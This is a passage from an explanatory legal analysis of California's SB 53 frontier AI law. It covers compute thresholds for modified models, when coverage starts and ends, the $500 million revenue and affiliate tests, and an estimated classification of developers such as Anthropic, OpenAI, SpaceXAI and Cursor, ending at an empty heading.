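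In the EU, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the "provider" of the new version, with legal duties of its own, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines treat using more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change. The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more operations, so a fixed number would be easier to reach with a large model than with a small one.

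A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the new provider needs to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties to assess and reduce that risk.

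Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether several small modifications count together towards the one-third mark, and it advises companies to keep a running total. The guidelines also don't specify who is responsible for a modification below that mark. Orrick infers that it is usually the original provider, even though that provider did not make the change.

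| Case | SB 53, narrow reading | SB 53, broad reading | SB 1047 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company adds 10^23 operations to another's model of 2 × 10^26 | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer | Below the fine-tuning trigger | Not a provider on compute alone (0.05% of the original) |
| A company adds 5 × 10^25 to another's model of 8 × 10^25 | Neither is a frontier developer | The later company is | Trigger does not apply, because the original model is too small | The later company is a provider (62.5% of the original) |
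| Two subsidiaries each do 6 × 10^25 of one run | Neither is, though the parent may be | Both are | One "person" if they act in concert | Usually whoever markets the model, or has it developed and then markets it |

California's lawmakers therefore knew how to write a numerical rule for companies that modify models, and they left it out of SB 53. The broad reading could still be right if SB 53 replaced that separate trigger with a single running total, but a company could then fall under the Act after adding 10^23 operations or fewer, whereas SB 1047 required 3 × 10^25. The Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", so it would be strange if the new law covered far more of these companies than the old bill.

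### A real product: Composer 2.5

Some companies build on another company's model and do most of the training themselves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding model, released in May 2026, that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor's further training used 85% of the compute, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks at a fraction*. Cursor had released Composer 2, built on the same base, two months earlier. A Cursor employee estimated that the base accounted for about a quarter of that model's pretraining, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026).

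Cursor has published shares, not a number of operations, but a rough estimate is possible. Build Fast with AI describes a chart from Cursor that assigns 7.5% of the compute to Kimi K2, the original base, and another 7.5% to its update, K2.5. Digital Applied reports that Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives K2.5 32 billion active parameters. If K2 had the same number, the standard formula gives:

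6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

If that is 7.5% of the total, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10^25 operations, of which Cursor used about 3.4 × 10^25. Two of these figures come from secondary sources, and the chart may not measure compute exactly as the Act does. But the model would reach SB 53's threshold only if the true total were 2.5 times this estimate, so Composer 2.5 probably falls outside the Act on either reading.

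If the total were higher, Cursor could also argue that the Act doesn't cover Composer 2, because the Act covers only models "designed for generality of output" and Cursor's technical report describes Composer 2 as a specialised model for software engineering. That argument might fail, because a coding model also answers questions and writes plans, and the Act has no test for how general a model must be.

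SB 1047 would not have covered Composer 2.5 either. Cursor's own training was slightly above the 3 × 10^25 threshold, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and Kimi K2.5 was far too small to be one. Cursor did exceed the threshold in the EU guidelines, which is one-third of the original model's compute, because it used more than five times that model's compute.

The choice between the two readings of SB 53 matters less when the company modifying a model does a larger share of the total training. If it does 85%, the readings differ only when the total is between 10^26 and about 1.18 × 10^26 operations. Above that range, the company's own training exceeds the threshold.

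Cursor's next model raises the question of shared training instead. Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute, or roughly 4 × 10^26 operations on the estimate above. The two were separate companies at the time, but SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026 (Cursor, 2026). At least one of them must use 2 × 10^26 operations or more, however they divide the run. On the narrow reading, only a company that used a quarter of the compute or less could claim not to be a frontier developer.

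### When does coverage begin and end?

Coverage can begin on the first day of training, but only if the company intends to pass the compute threshold. A company that has bought the chips and approved the budget but hasn't started training is not yet a frontier developer. Small experimental runs probably don't count as starting either. The European Commission similarly treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pretraining run.

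A company's intention should leave evidence, because a run of this size requires a budget, a schedule and a reservation of chips, all of which are recorded. The case is harder if a company plans to stop at 8 × 10^25 operations and continue only if the results are good. That doesn't seem to be an intention to pass 10^26 until the company decides to continue, though a court might be sceptical if the company had already reserved the chips for the longer run.

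The EU expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the EU threshold. SB 53 requires no such notice, so a company can become a frontier developer without anyone outside it knowing.

Early coverage matters most to employees, because the whistleblower protections apply as soon as the company is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework from that moment, with no grace period. A company on its first training run of this size could argue, with some justification, that it has nothing to publish yet, because the framework must apply to its "frontier models" and it has none until the run passes 10^26 operations. But the framework must also explain how the company will decide whether a model is dangerous, which is most useful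 before training ends.

Nothing in the definition ends a company's status as a frontier developer after it has trained a frontier model. "Has trained" and "has used" have no time limit, whereas the revenue test covers only the preceding calendar year. Nelson Mullins similarly advises that a company that qualifies because of a particular model keeps its duties for that model even if it later uses less compute. The text seems to go further, because it defines the company itself as a frontier developer, not only in relation to one model. A company that trained a frontier model in 2026 and only small ones afterwards would still be a frontier developer in 2030, and the Act would still protect its safety staff. Most of its other duties would have little effect unless it released or modified a frontier model.

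A company that deletes the model or sells its weights is still a frontier developer, because it trained the model. A buyer of the weights has not trained anything, so under the law's text it is not a frontier developer until it does enough training of its own. If a buyer acquires the whole company and keeps it as a subsidiary, the subsidiary remains a frontier developer and the buyer's revenue counts towards the $500 million test. The main exception is a company that abandons its only qualifying run before reaching 10^26 operations, as in the earlier example.

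In its yearly review, the Department of Technology must consider how to keep "frontier developer" limited to companies "who are themselves at the frontier". A company that trained one frontier model years ago and then fell behind would no longer match that description, but it would remain a frontier developer until the Legislature changed the definition.

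## How does the $500 million revenue test work?

A company that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer indefinitely, but whether it counts as a large frontier developer can change every January. Under section 22757.11(j), it does if the company and its affiliates "collectively had annual gross revenues" of more than $500 million in the calendar year before. Its status in 2027 therefore depends on the combined gross revenues of the company and its affiliates in 2026. Revenues of exactly $500 million don't meet the test.

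### What income counts?

The Act does not define "annual gross revenues" or limit the test to revenue from AI or from California. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill's final passage, notes that the figure is company-wide. It cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. Any of them would enter the upper tier when it started training a frontier model, even with no AI revenue.

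Worldwide revenue almost certainly counts toward SB 53's $500 million threshold, so a developer with sales of $40 million in California and $600 million elsewhere would exceed it. California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, has a revenue test in almost the same words, with a threshold of $25 million before inflation adjustments. *FSOR Appendix A*, the California Attorney General's official replies to comments on the privacy regulations, says that the law does not limit the test to revenue from Californians and that a regulation adding such a limit would be inconsistent with the law. The same reasoning applies to SB 53.

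Gross revenue is revenue before costs. A company with $520 million in sales is a large frontier developer even if it spends $3 billion. A startup that spends $2 billion on computing and sells $50 million of services is a frontier developer but not a large one. A company's valuation doesn't count as revenue because it is an estimate of what the shares are worth. Neither does money from investors, who receive shares in return, or from lenders, who must be repaid.

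It is less clear whether interest on that money counts as revenue. Suppose a startup has raised $10 billion, keeps it in government bonds paying 4%, and has sales of $150 million. The bonds earn $400 million a year, so its total income is $550 million. Most companies report interest separately from revenue, which would put the startup's revenue far below $500 million. But California's climate disclosure rules, which also use a $500 million threshold for some duties, use the tax law's definition of "gross receipts". Goodwin's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that this includes interest, dividends, rents and royalties.

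The ordinary accounting meaning seems better for SB 53, because the Act uses the word "revenues" and doesn't refer to tax law. The best argument for counting interest as revenue is that the Act requires the Department of Technology to keep the upper tier focused on "well-resourced" developers, and a company with $10 billion in the bank is well-resourced.

The Act also doesn't say how to count sales made through another company. If customers pay a cloud provider $600 million for a developer's models and the provider keeps $150 million, the developer's revenue could be $600 million or $450 million. Under US accounting standards, the figure depends mainly on whether the developer or the provider controls the service before the customer receives it.

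### When does another company's revenue count?

The Act defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. A developer's affiliates therefore include its parent company, subsidiaries and sister companies. All of an affiliate's revenue counts, even if the owner holds only part of its shares.

An AI company with no sales is a large frontier developer from the day it starts training a frontier model if it is wholly owned by a conglomerate that earns $30 billion a year from shipping and supermarkets. The duties fall on the AI company, and the conglomerate is not itself a frontier developer unless it also meets the compute test. The result is the same if one investor owns 60% of the AI company and 70% of a mining company with $3 billion in revenue, because the two companies are under common control.

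Sales within a group could be counted twice. Suppose a developer sells $300 million of AI services to a sister company, which resells them to the public for $400 million. The two figures add up to $700 million, but the group received only $400 million from outside. Nelson Mullins advises companies to use consolidated gross revenue, which leaves out internal sales. The California Air Resources Board's *California Climate Disclosures* (2026), a July draft of changes to the climate rules, also excludes sales within a group that files taxes together. Excluding internal sales is sensible for SB 53 too. But a developer's own consolidated accounts normally cover only itself and its subsidiaries, so it must also find out what its parent and sister companies earned.

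The hardest question is what counts as control, which the Act doesn't define. Suppose a technology company with $50 billion in revenue buys 40% of the voting shares in a developer with $100 million. If that stake gives the company control, the developer moves to the upper tier. If not, the company's revenue doesn't count.

Section 160 of the California Corporations Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, defines control as the power to direct a corporation's management and policies, and uses a majority of the votes as the test only for a few named sections. A federal securities rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) has a similar definition and adds that this power can come from shares, a contract or some other source. The federal rule is probably the closest guide because it defines the same three expressions that SB 53 uses: "controlling", "controlled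 by" and "under common control with".

A minority stake can be enough for control under this approach. *40% Is Less Than A Majority But Can It Be "Control"?* (2014) discusses *Busse v. United Panam Financial Corp.*, in which a California appeals court found that shareholders had adequately alleged common control, partly because one defendant owned about 40% of the shares. The court reasoned that a 40% owner can easily put allies on the board if no rival holds a large block. The case was still at an early stage, and the court did not decide whether the defendant actually had control.

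Whether an investor with 40% of the shares can elect most of the board also depends on the voting rules. Under ordinary voting, the owners of the other 60% can choose the whole board if they act together. Some companies instead use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates. With five seats and 100 shares voting, an investor with 40 shares can be sure of electing only two directors, because guaranteeing a third takes 51.

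Smaller stakes are less likely to give control, but no percentage is decisive. Securities Lawyer 101's *What Is an Affiliate* reports that Securities and Exchange Commission staff treat even a 10% holding as only one factor, along with others such as management positions and business ties.

Other California laws use fixed percentages to define control. Under *Financial Code section 31038*, as published by Public.Law, the power to vote 35% of any class of shares is enough. The privacy law, in a copy published by Prighter, combines a majority test with a broader test for "controlling influence". The table applies these definitions to the technology company's 40% stake, assuming that the company has no other power over the developer.

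| Law | Test for control | Other 60% widely spread | One rival holds the other 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations Code, general definition | Power to direct management and policies | Possibly | Probably not |
| Federal securities rule | The same, whether through shares, contract or otherwise | Possibly | Probably not |
| Financial Code section 31038 | 35% of the votes in any class, or power to direct management | Yes | Yes |
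| Privacy law | More than 50% of the votes in any class, control over the election of most directors, or a controlling influence | Possibly | Probably not |
| Climate rules, July 2026 draft | Mainly more than 50% of shares, votes, or shared owners, directors or officers | No | No |

A large supplier, such as one that provides nearly all of a developer's chips, could also have great influence over the developer. The Financial Code definition excludes power from an ordinary commercial contract for goods or non-management services. SB 53 has no such exclusion, but a court would probably reach the same result, because a supplier that can set a high price still doesn't run its customer's business. The result would be different if the contract let the supplier appoint most of the board.

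### The one-year lag

Suppose a frontier developer has revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027. It is a smaller frontier developer throughout 2027 and becomes a large one on January 1, 2028. If its sales grow about 17% each month, its 2027 revenue passes $500 million in June. By December it takes in about $344 million a month, but it can still release a new frontier model without a published framework or a summary of any risk assessments.

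This company would have even longer under the climate rules, which use the lower of its revenues in the two previous fiscal years. If its fiscal year matched the calendar year, it would first meet their $500 million test in 2029.

SB 53 counts the revenue a company "had" in the preceding calendar year, not the "run rate" that AI companies often announce, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A developer that takes in $58.3 million in December has a run rate of about $700 million, but if its recorded revenue for the year is only $450 million, it stays in the lower tier for the whole of the next year. One could argue that "annual" revenues include annualised ones, but "had" refers to revenue the company actually received that year. A company that recorded $600 million but took in only $30 million in December is in the upper tier, despite a run rate of $360 million.

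Recorded revenue can also differ from cash received. If customers of the company with $450 million in revenue had also paid it $120 million in December for services it would provide the following year, it would have received $570 million in cash. Ordinary accounting would record the $120 million as revenue the following year, as the company provided the services. The Act doesn't specify an accounting method, but this one fits the word "revenues" better than counting cash does.

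A company can also return to the lower tier. If its revenue is $620 million in 2026 and $480 million in 2027, it is a large frontier developer in 2027 but moves to the lower tier on January 1, 2028. It then has only that tier's duties, which include keeping for five years the unredacted versions of any documents it published with redactions. The state could presumably still seek a penalty for violations the company committed in 2027, since it was a large frontier developer then.

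The upper-tier duties begin on January 1, but many companies need several weeks after the year ends to finalise their accounts. A company that expects revenue of about $500 million would be wise to have a framework ready by January 1.

The test is less clear when a company changes hands during the year. Suppose a conglomerate that had revenues of $30 billion in 2026 buys a smaller frontier developer on June 1, 2027. The developer might become a large frontier developer that day, because it now has an affiliate with that revenue. Or it might become one only on January 1, 2028, because the two companies were not affiliates in 2026 and so did not "collectively" have that revenue.

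The first reading seems better because the definition of an affiliate is in the present tense and the Act sets no date for checking who controls whom. The Attorney General had left open when the privacy law's revenue threshold takes effect for a business that has just reached it, but a later amendment made clear that businesses check their revenue on January 1, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. SB 53 has no similar wording. The drawback of the first reading is that a developer with little revenue of its own would drop to the lower tier on the day a rich parent company sold it.

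Companies whose fiscal year is not the calendar year have to recalculate their revenue by calendar year. Suppose a developer's fiscal year runs from July to June, and it earns $180 million in the first half of 2026, $250 million in the second half and $310 million in the first half of 2027. Its revenue for the fiscal year ending in June 2027 is $560 million, but its revenue for calendar 2026 is $430 million, so it remains in the lower tier throughout 2027. Foreign companies must also convert their revenue into dollars, and the Act doesn't specify an exchange rate. Revenue of 3.55 billion yuan is $507 million at seven yuan to the dollar and $493 million at 7.2.

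### Can outsiders check a company's tier?

Publicly traded companies publish their revenue, but private ones generally don't have to. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to declare its tier or give the state its accounts. If a frontier developer hasn't published a framework, an outsider may be unable to tell whether its revenue is below the threshold or it is breaking the law. The Attorney General could presumably obtain the figures through an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to start one.

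The climate rules are stricter. Under the July draft, companies that meet the revenue test must keep tax records showing that they do for five years and provide them to the Air Resources Board on request. The California Department of Technology's page on its yearly review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lists the factors the department must consider, including whether people other than the developer can verify that a definition applies. Under the present revenue test, outsiders would find that hard to verify for a private company with revenue near $500 million.

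The $500 million threshold also has no inflation adjustment. The privacy law's revenue threshold does have one, and Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.199.95* shows that the state's privacy agency must update it every odd-numbered year. The first update, in January 2025, raised it 6.5%, from $25 million to $26.625 million. If prices rise by 3% a year, SB 53's threshold will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so it will gradually reach smaller companies unless the Legislature changes it.

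### Universities and nonprofits

SB 53 has no exemption for nonprofits or government bodies. The privacy law generally covers only for-profit organisations, and the climate rules exempt government bodies and tax-exempt nonprofits. Under SB 53, a private university that earned $6 billion from tuition and its hospitals would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model, even if it gave the model away.

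A public university has a better argument that the Act doesn't cover it. A frontier developer must be a "person", which SB 53 doesn't define. Some other California laws expressly define that word to include public bodies. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.200*, for example, includes a "public entity". A public university could argue that the Legislature would have done the same in SB 53 if it had meant to regulate the state's own institutions. But the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a model's risks don't depend on who owns the laboratory.

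It is also unclear whether donations count as revenue. Nonprofits normally record gifts as revenue, so a research institute that received $600 million in donations could be in the upper tier, while a startup that raised the same amount from investors would not be. Under the climate rules' definition, gifts probably wouldn't count, because they don't come from selling something, providing a service or letting others use property or capital.

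A nonprofit can also be an affiliate. Counsel Stack's *California § 5045*, from the state's nonprofit corporation law, defines control the same way as the general definition for business corporations. If a charitable foundation appoints most of an AI company's board, the foundation's revenue probably counts towards the company's $500 million, even if the foundation owns no shares.

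## Which companies fall into each tier?

There is no official public list of the companies that SB 53 covers, and the Act doesn't require any agency to keep one. Each company has to decide for itself whether it meets the definitions. The National Law Review advises businesses to keep checking, because the definitions will probably expand. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual reports on critical safety incidents, which won't identify covered developers either.

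Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, are almost certainly large frontier developers. OpenAI and Google very probably are too, and Meta probably is. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia easily pass the revenue test, but it is unclear whether any of them has trained a large enough model. No company is publicly confirmed to be in the lower tier.

A Brookings article estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model meets the compute threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a company with no model above 10^26 operations is covered only if it has started training one. The second claim also conflicts with outside estimates of the compute used to train Grok 3, released in February 2025.

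### Where the evidence comes from

The best evidence that SB 53 covers a company is the company's own statement that it does. Anthropic made one in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework written for the Act. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had voluntary safety frameworks before Newsom signed the Act, so a framework is evidence of coverage only if the company presents it as the one SB 53 requires. Even then, the company may be publishing it out of caution.

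Developers usually keep their operation counts secret, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI lists models that it believes took more than 10^25 operations to train, with data up to mid-2025. Where a developer has published enough about its model or its chips, Epoch uses the two standard methods of counting. Otherwise it often estimates compute from test scores, by fitting a curve to the scores of models with known compute and finding the amount that would normally produce the model's score.

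Epoch checked this method on models whose true figures it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 operations, compared with a true figure of 7.9 × 10^24. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. The method also overestimates when a developer gets better results from the same amount of computing, because the higher score looks like the result of a larger training run.

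Epoch AI's wider database, *Data on AI Models*, labels a figure "confident" if it is accurate to within a factor of three, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. The true value behind a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 operations could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27, so the estimate is little help in judging whether a model crosses the 10^26 threshold.

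A company's total spending on computing is an even worse guide to the size of one training run. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million hours of H100 time at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent that quarter. Much of the rest goes on serving customers and on experiments. Josh You told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that the big companies use a lot of computing to find out which training methods work best.

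Revenue is easier to check. The tier for 2026 depends on revenue in 2025, and Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia each publish accounts showing more than $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were private in 2025, but both were clearly above the $500 million threshold. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) gives OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 as more than $20 billion. That is a rate rather than recorded revenue, but at that rate OpenAI would take in $500 million in about nine days. Anthropic had revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

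### The likely classification

The compute figures in this table come from Epoch AI, except for the earlier rough estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Most are for models from 2025 or before, so a company may have done a larger training run since.

| Developer | Compute evidence | Revenue, with affiliates | Tier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Grok 3: 4.6 × 10^26; Grok 4: about 5 × 10^26 | Above $500 million | Large | High |
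| Anthropic | Company's statement that most, but not all, of its 2026 models were below 10^26 | Above | Large | High |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5: 6.4 × 10^25, low precision | Above | Large | Fairly high |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 5 × 10^25; Gemini 1.5 Pro: 1.6 × 10^25; no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro | Above | Large | Fairly high |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth: 5.2 × 10^25, preliminary | Above | Probably large | Medium; compute in doubt |
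| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B: 1.8 × 10^25 | Above | Large if covered | Low; compute in doubt |
| Microsoft, Amazon | No model on Epoch's list | Above | Large if covered | Low; compute in doubt |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro: 2.5 × 10^25 | Above | Large if covered | Low; compute in doubt |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 72B: 7.9 × 10^24 | Above | Large if covered | Low; compute in doubt |
| Tencent | No model on Epoch's list | Above | Large if covered | Low; compute in doubt |
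| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 2.1 × 10^25, low precision | Unclear | Probably neither | Medium; both tests in doubt |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2: 1 × 10^24 | Unclear | Probably neither | Medium; both tests in doubt |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2: about 3 × 10^24 | Unclear | Probably neither | Medium; both tests in doubt |
| Safe Superintelligence | None | Probably below | Smaller if covered | Low; compute in doubt |
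| Thinking Machines, Reflection AI | None | Probably below | Smaller if covered | Low; compute in doubt |

**Anthropic.** On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

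"Most" implies that at least one model exceeded 10^26, though McCandlish named none. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public clues, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models were above the threshold and that Opus 5.5 probably was. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the first training run of the Opus 4 series, but now thinks the true figure may be about a quarter of that, which would put it below the threshold.

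Epoch's speculative figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, now looks doubtful too, because several more capable models released in 2026 used less compute than that. McCandlish's statement doesn't directly contradict the figure, since it covers only the 2026 models.

Anthropic is almost certainly a large frontier developer, but most of the models it released in 2026 are not frontier models and fall outside the Act's reporting duties.

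**OpenAI.** In October 2025 Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that outside analysts placed recent OpenAI models above the threshold, but the estimates are less certain than that suggests. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 operations, yet its note on Claude Opus 4 in the same list groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model of possibly similar scale. GPT-4.5 would be a frontier model if the listed figure were too low by a factor of 1.6, which is well within the usual error.

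OpenAI's later models might have crossed the threshold through reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis, the first GPT-5 models use GPT-4o as their pretrained model, which Epoch estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Later training would have to add another 6.2 × 10^25 operations to reach the 10^26 threshold.

OpenAI has probably trained at least one model above 10^26, given its resources and the many large models it has produced since GPT-4.5. McCandlish said that reliance on the compute threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the Act, which would mean that the OpenAI models involved were below 10^26. But IT之家 also reports him saying that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so his statement is weak evidence about OpenAI's models.

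Google is a similar case, but with fewer compute estimates. Epoch couldn't estimate the training compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded only that each probably took more than 10^25 operations. The case for including Google rests mainly on its computing resources and the years since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was already halfway to the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Meta published enough about its Llama models for more precise estimates. The largest, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch AI estimated its total training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 operations. If Meta never intended to go much beyond that, Behemoth didn't make it a frontier developer. But Epoch AI counts Meta among the five leading developers whose computing use it tracks, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, so Meta has probably done a larger training run since then.

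Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are each covered only if they have trained, or started to train, a frontier model of their own. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but those stakes don't make them frontier developers.

Microsoft said in August 2025 that it had trained its MAI-1-preview model on about 15,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 193 days to reach 10^26 operations, so the model was probably below the threshold. Epoch reviewed Microsoft's releases exhaustively and found no model above even 10^25, which makes Brookings's inclusion of Microsoft doubtful, at least for 2025. Epoch did not review Amazon as closely, so Amazon's absence from the list is weaker evidence. Nvidia would have needed a run more than five times as large as the one for Nemotron-4 340B to reach the threshold.

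### SpaceXAI and Cursor: a tier that depends on affiliates

The outside evidence on compute is strongest for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, based on the training time, the available hardware, and statements by the company and its founder, Elon Musk. Epoch rates this estimate as high-precision. Even a third of that total would be 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the law's threshold of 10^26.

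SpaceXAI's revenue includes advertising and subscription income from the social network X, which xAI bought in March 2025. Without that income, SpaceXAI's tier could have been less obvious, because its AI products are newer than OpenAI's. For example, if those products had brought in $400 million in 2025 and nothing else counted, SpaceXAI would have been a smaller frontier developer throughout 2026.

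SpaceX's revenue from rocket launches and satellite internet, billions of dollars a year, also counts. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI in 2025, so the companies were affiliates even before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's 2025 revenue therefore put SpaceXAI in the upper tier from January 1, 2026, the day the Act took effect, whether or not Musk also controls Tesla.

Cursor's tier could depend entirely on its parent. Composer 2.5 was probably too small to make Cursor a frontier developer. The much larger model it has been training with SpaceXAI might, depending on how the two divide the work and whose computing operations count toward the threshold.

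If that run does make Cursor a frontier developer, its tier no longer depends on its own sales, because SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Cursor could be a large frontier developer from that day on the reading that looks at a company's current affiliates, but not until January 1, 2027 on the other reading. From then on, both readings give the same result, because the companies were affiliates for the last four and a half months of 2026 and SpaceX's revenue over that period is far more than $500 million.

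### Safe Superintelligence and the empty-looking lower tier

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of a company with a lot of money and little or no revenue. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two others in 2024, and by April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. The founders said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then.

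Only the compute test is in doubt, because the company hasn't published the size of its training runs and Epoch's list includes none of its models. It could certainly afford to cross the threshold. The $140 million of chip time calculated earlier is less than 5% of $3 billion, although staff, experiments and failed runs would add a lot to the real cost.

If Safe Superintelligence has crossed the compute threshold, it is probably in the lower tier. Even if interest counts as revenue, $3 billion in bonds paying 4% would earn only $120 million a year, well below the $500 million revenue threshold. Alphabet and Nvidia have invested in the company, but either one's revenue would put it in the upper tier only if that investor controlled it, and a minority stake is not enough by itself.

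Even if Safe Superintelligence is covered, the public might never learn it. A smaller frontier developer does not have to publish anything until it releases a frontier model, so one that releases none could stay in the lower tier for years and comply fully without any public record. The lack of confirmed members is therefore weak evidence that the tier is empty.

Thinking Machines and Reflection AI each raised about $2 billion in 2025. Thinking Machines offers a service called Tinker that lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on its computers. Even if the Act attributes that training to Thinking Machines, as seems sensible, the company doesn't reach the threshold by adding up its customers' jobs, because the Act counts operations for each model separately. If a thousand customers each use 10^23 operations on different models, each model's total rises by only 10^23.

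Reflection AI raised its money to build frontier open-weight models. If it releases one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, it will have to publish a transparency report, which could publicly place it in the lower tier. For both companies, the compute test comes first. Revenue would matter only if their sales grew quickly or a company with high revenue took control of them.

### Mistral, the Chinese developers and the Act's reach

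Mistral, a French company, was well below the compute threshold in Epoch's data. Mistral Large 2 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and a frontier model would have required nearly five times as many. If Mistral trained one, its revenue would determine its tier.

The largest Chinese model with a figure on the same list was Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10^25, followed by ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models were below the threshold. Chinese developers also have less hardware than American ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States.

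But a run of 10^26 operations no longer needs an exceptional share of the world's chips, and 20,000 H100s could finish one in about five months. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer that started at Doubao-pro's level and increased its compute at that rate would pass 10^26 in a little over 10 months. ByteDance could well have done so by now, and Alibaba and Tencent have the money to. All three have annual revenues of tens of billions of dollars or more, so each would enter the upper tier as soon as it passed 10^26.

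DeepSeek's tier would depend on its affiliates. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund business that financed it, so High-Flyer's revenue would count towards the $500 million along with DeepSeek's own. That revenue would normally include the fees High-Flyer earns but not the money it invests for clients. Moonshot would first have to meet the compute threshold, and training Kimi K2 took less than a thirtieth of the compute required.

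The Act's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention where the company is based or where it trains its models, so a Texas company with a data centre in Tennessee can qualify, and so can a company in Paris or Hangzhou. Singer and Phillips-Robins say a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model "in California". The statute doesn't include those words, but their reading makes sense because California courts presume that state laws don't govern conduct entirely outside the state unless the Legislature clearly intended them to.

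A foreign developer that offers its chatbot to Californians, or sells access to businesses there, would struggle to argue that it has no connection with the state. The connection is less clear for a developer that only posts its model weights on a website accessible worldwide. In practice, the Act probably doesn't reach a foreign developer with no customers, staff or releases in California, even if the definition includes it.

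California could enforce the Act more easily against Alibaba or ByteDance, which have business interests in the United States, than against a company with no assets there. Smaller frontier developers abroad face even less risk, because the Act's civil penalties apply only to large ones. The whistleblower rules are part of California's Labor Code and probably protect only people who work in the state, not a covered Chinese company's safety staff in Beijing.

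### How many models have passed 10^26?

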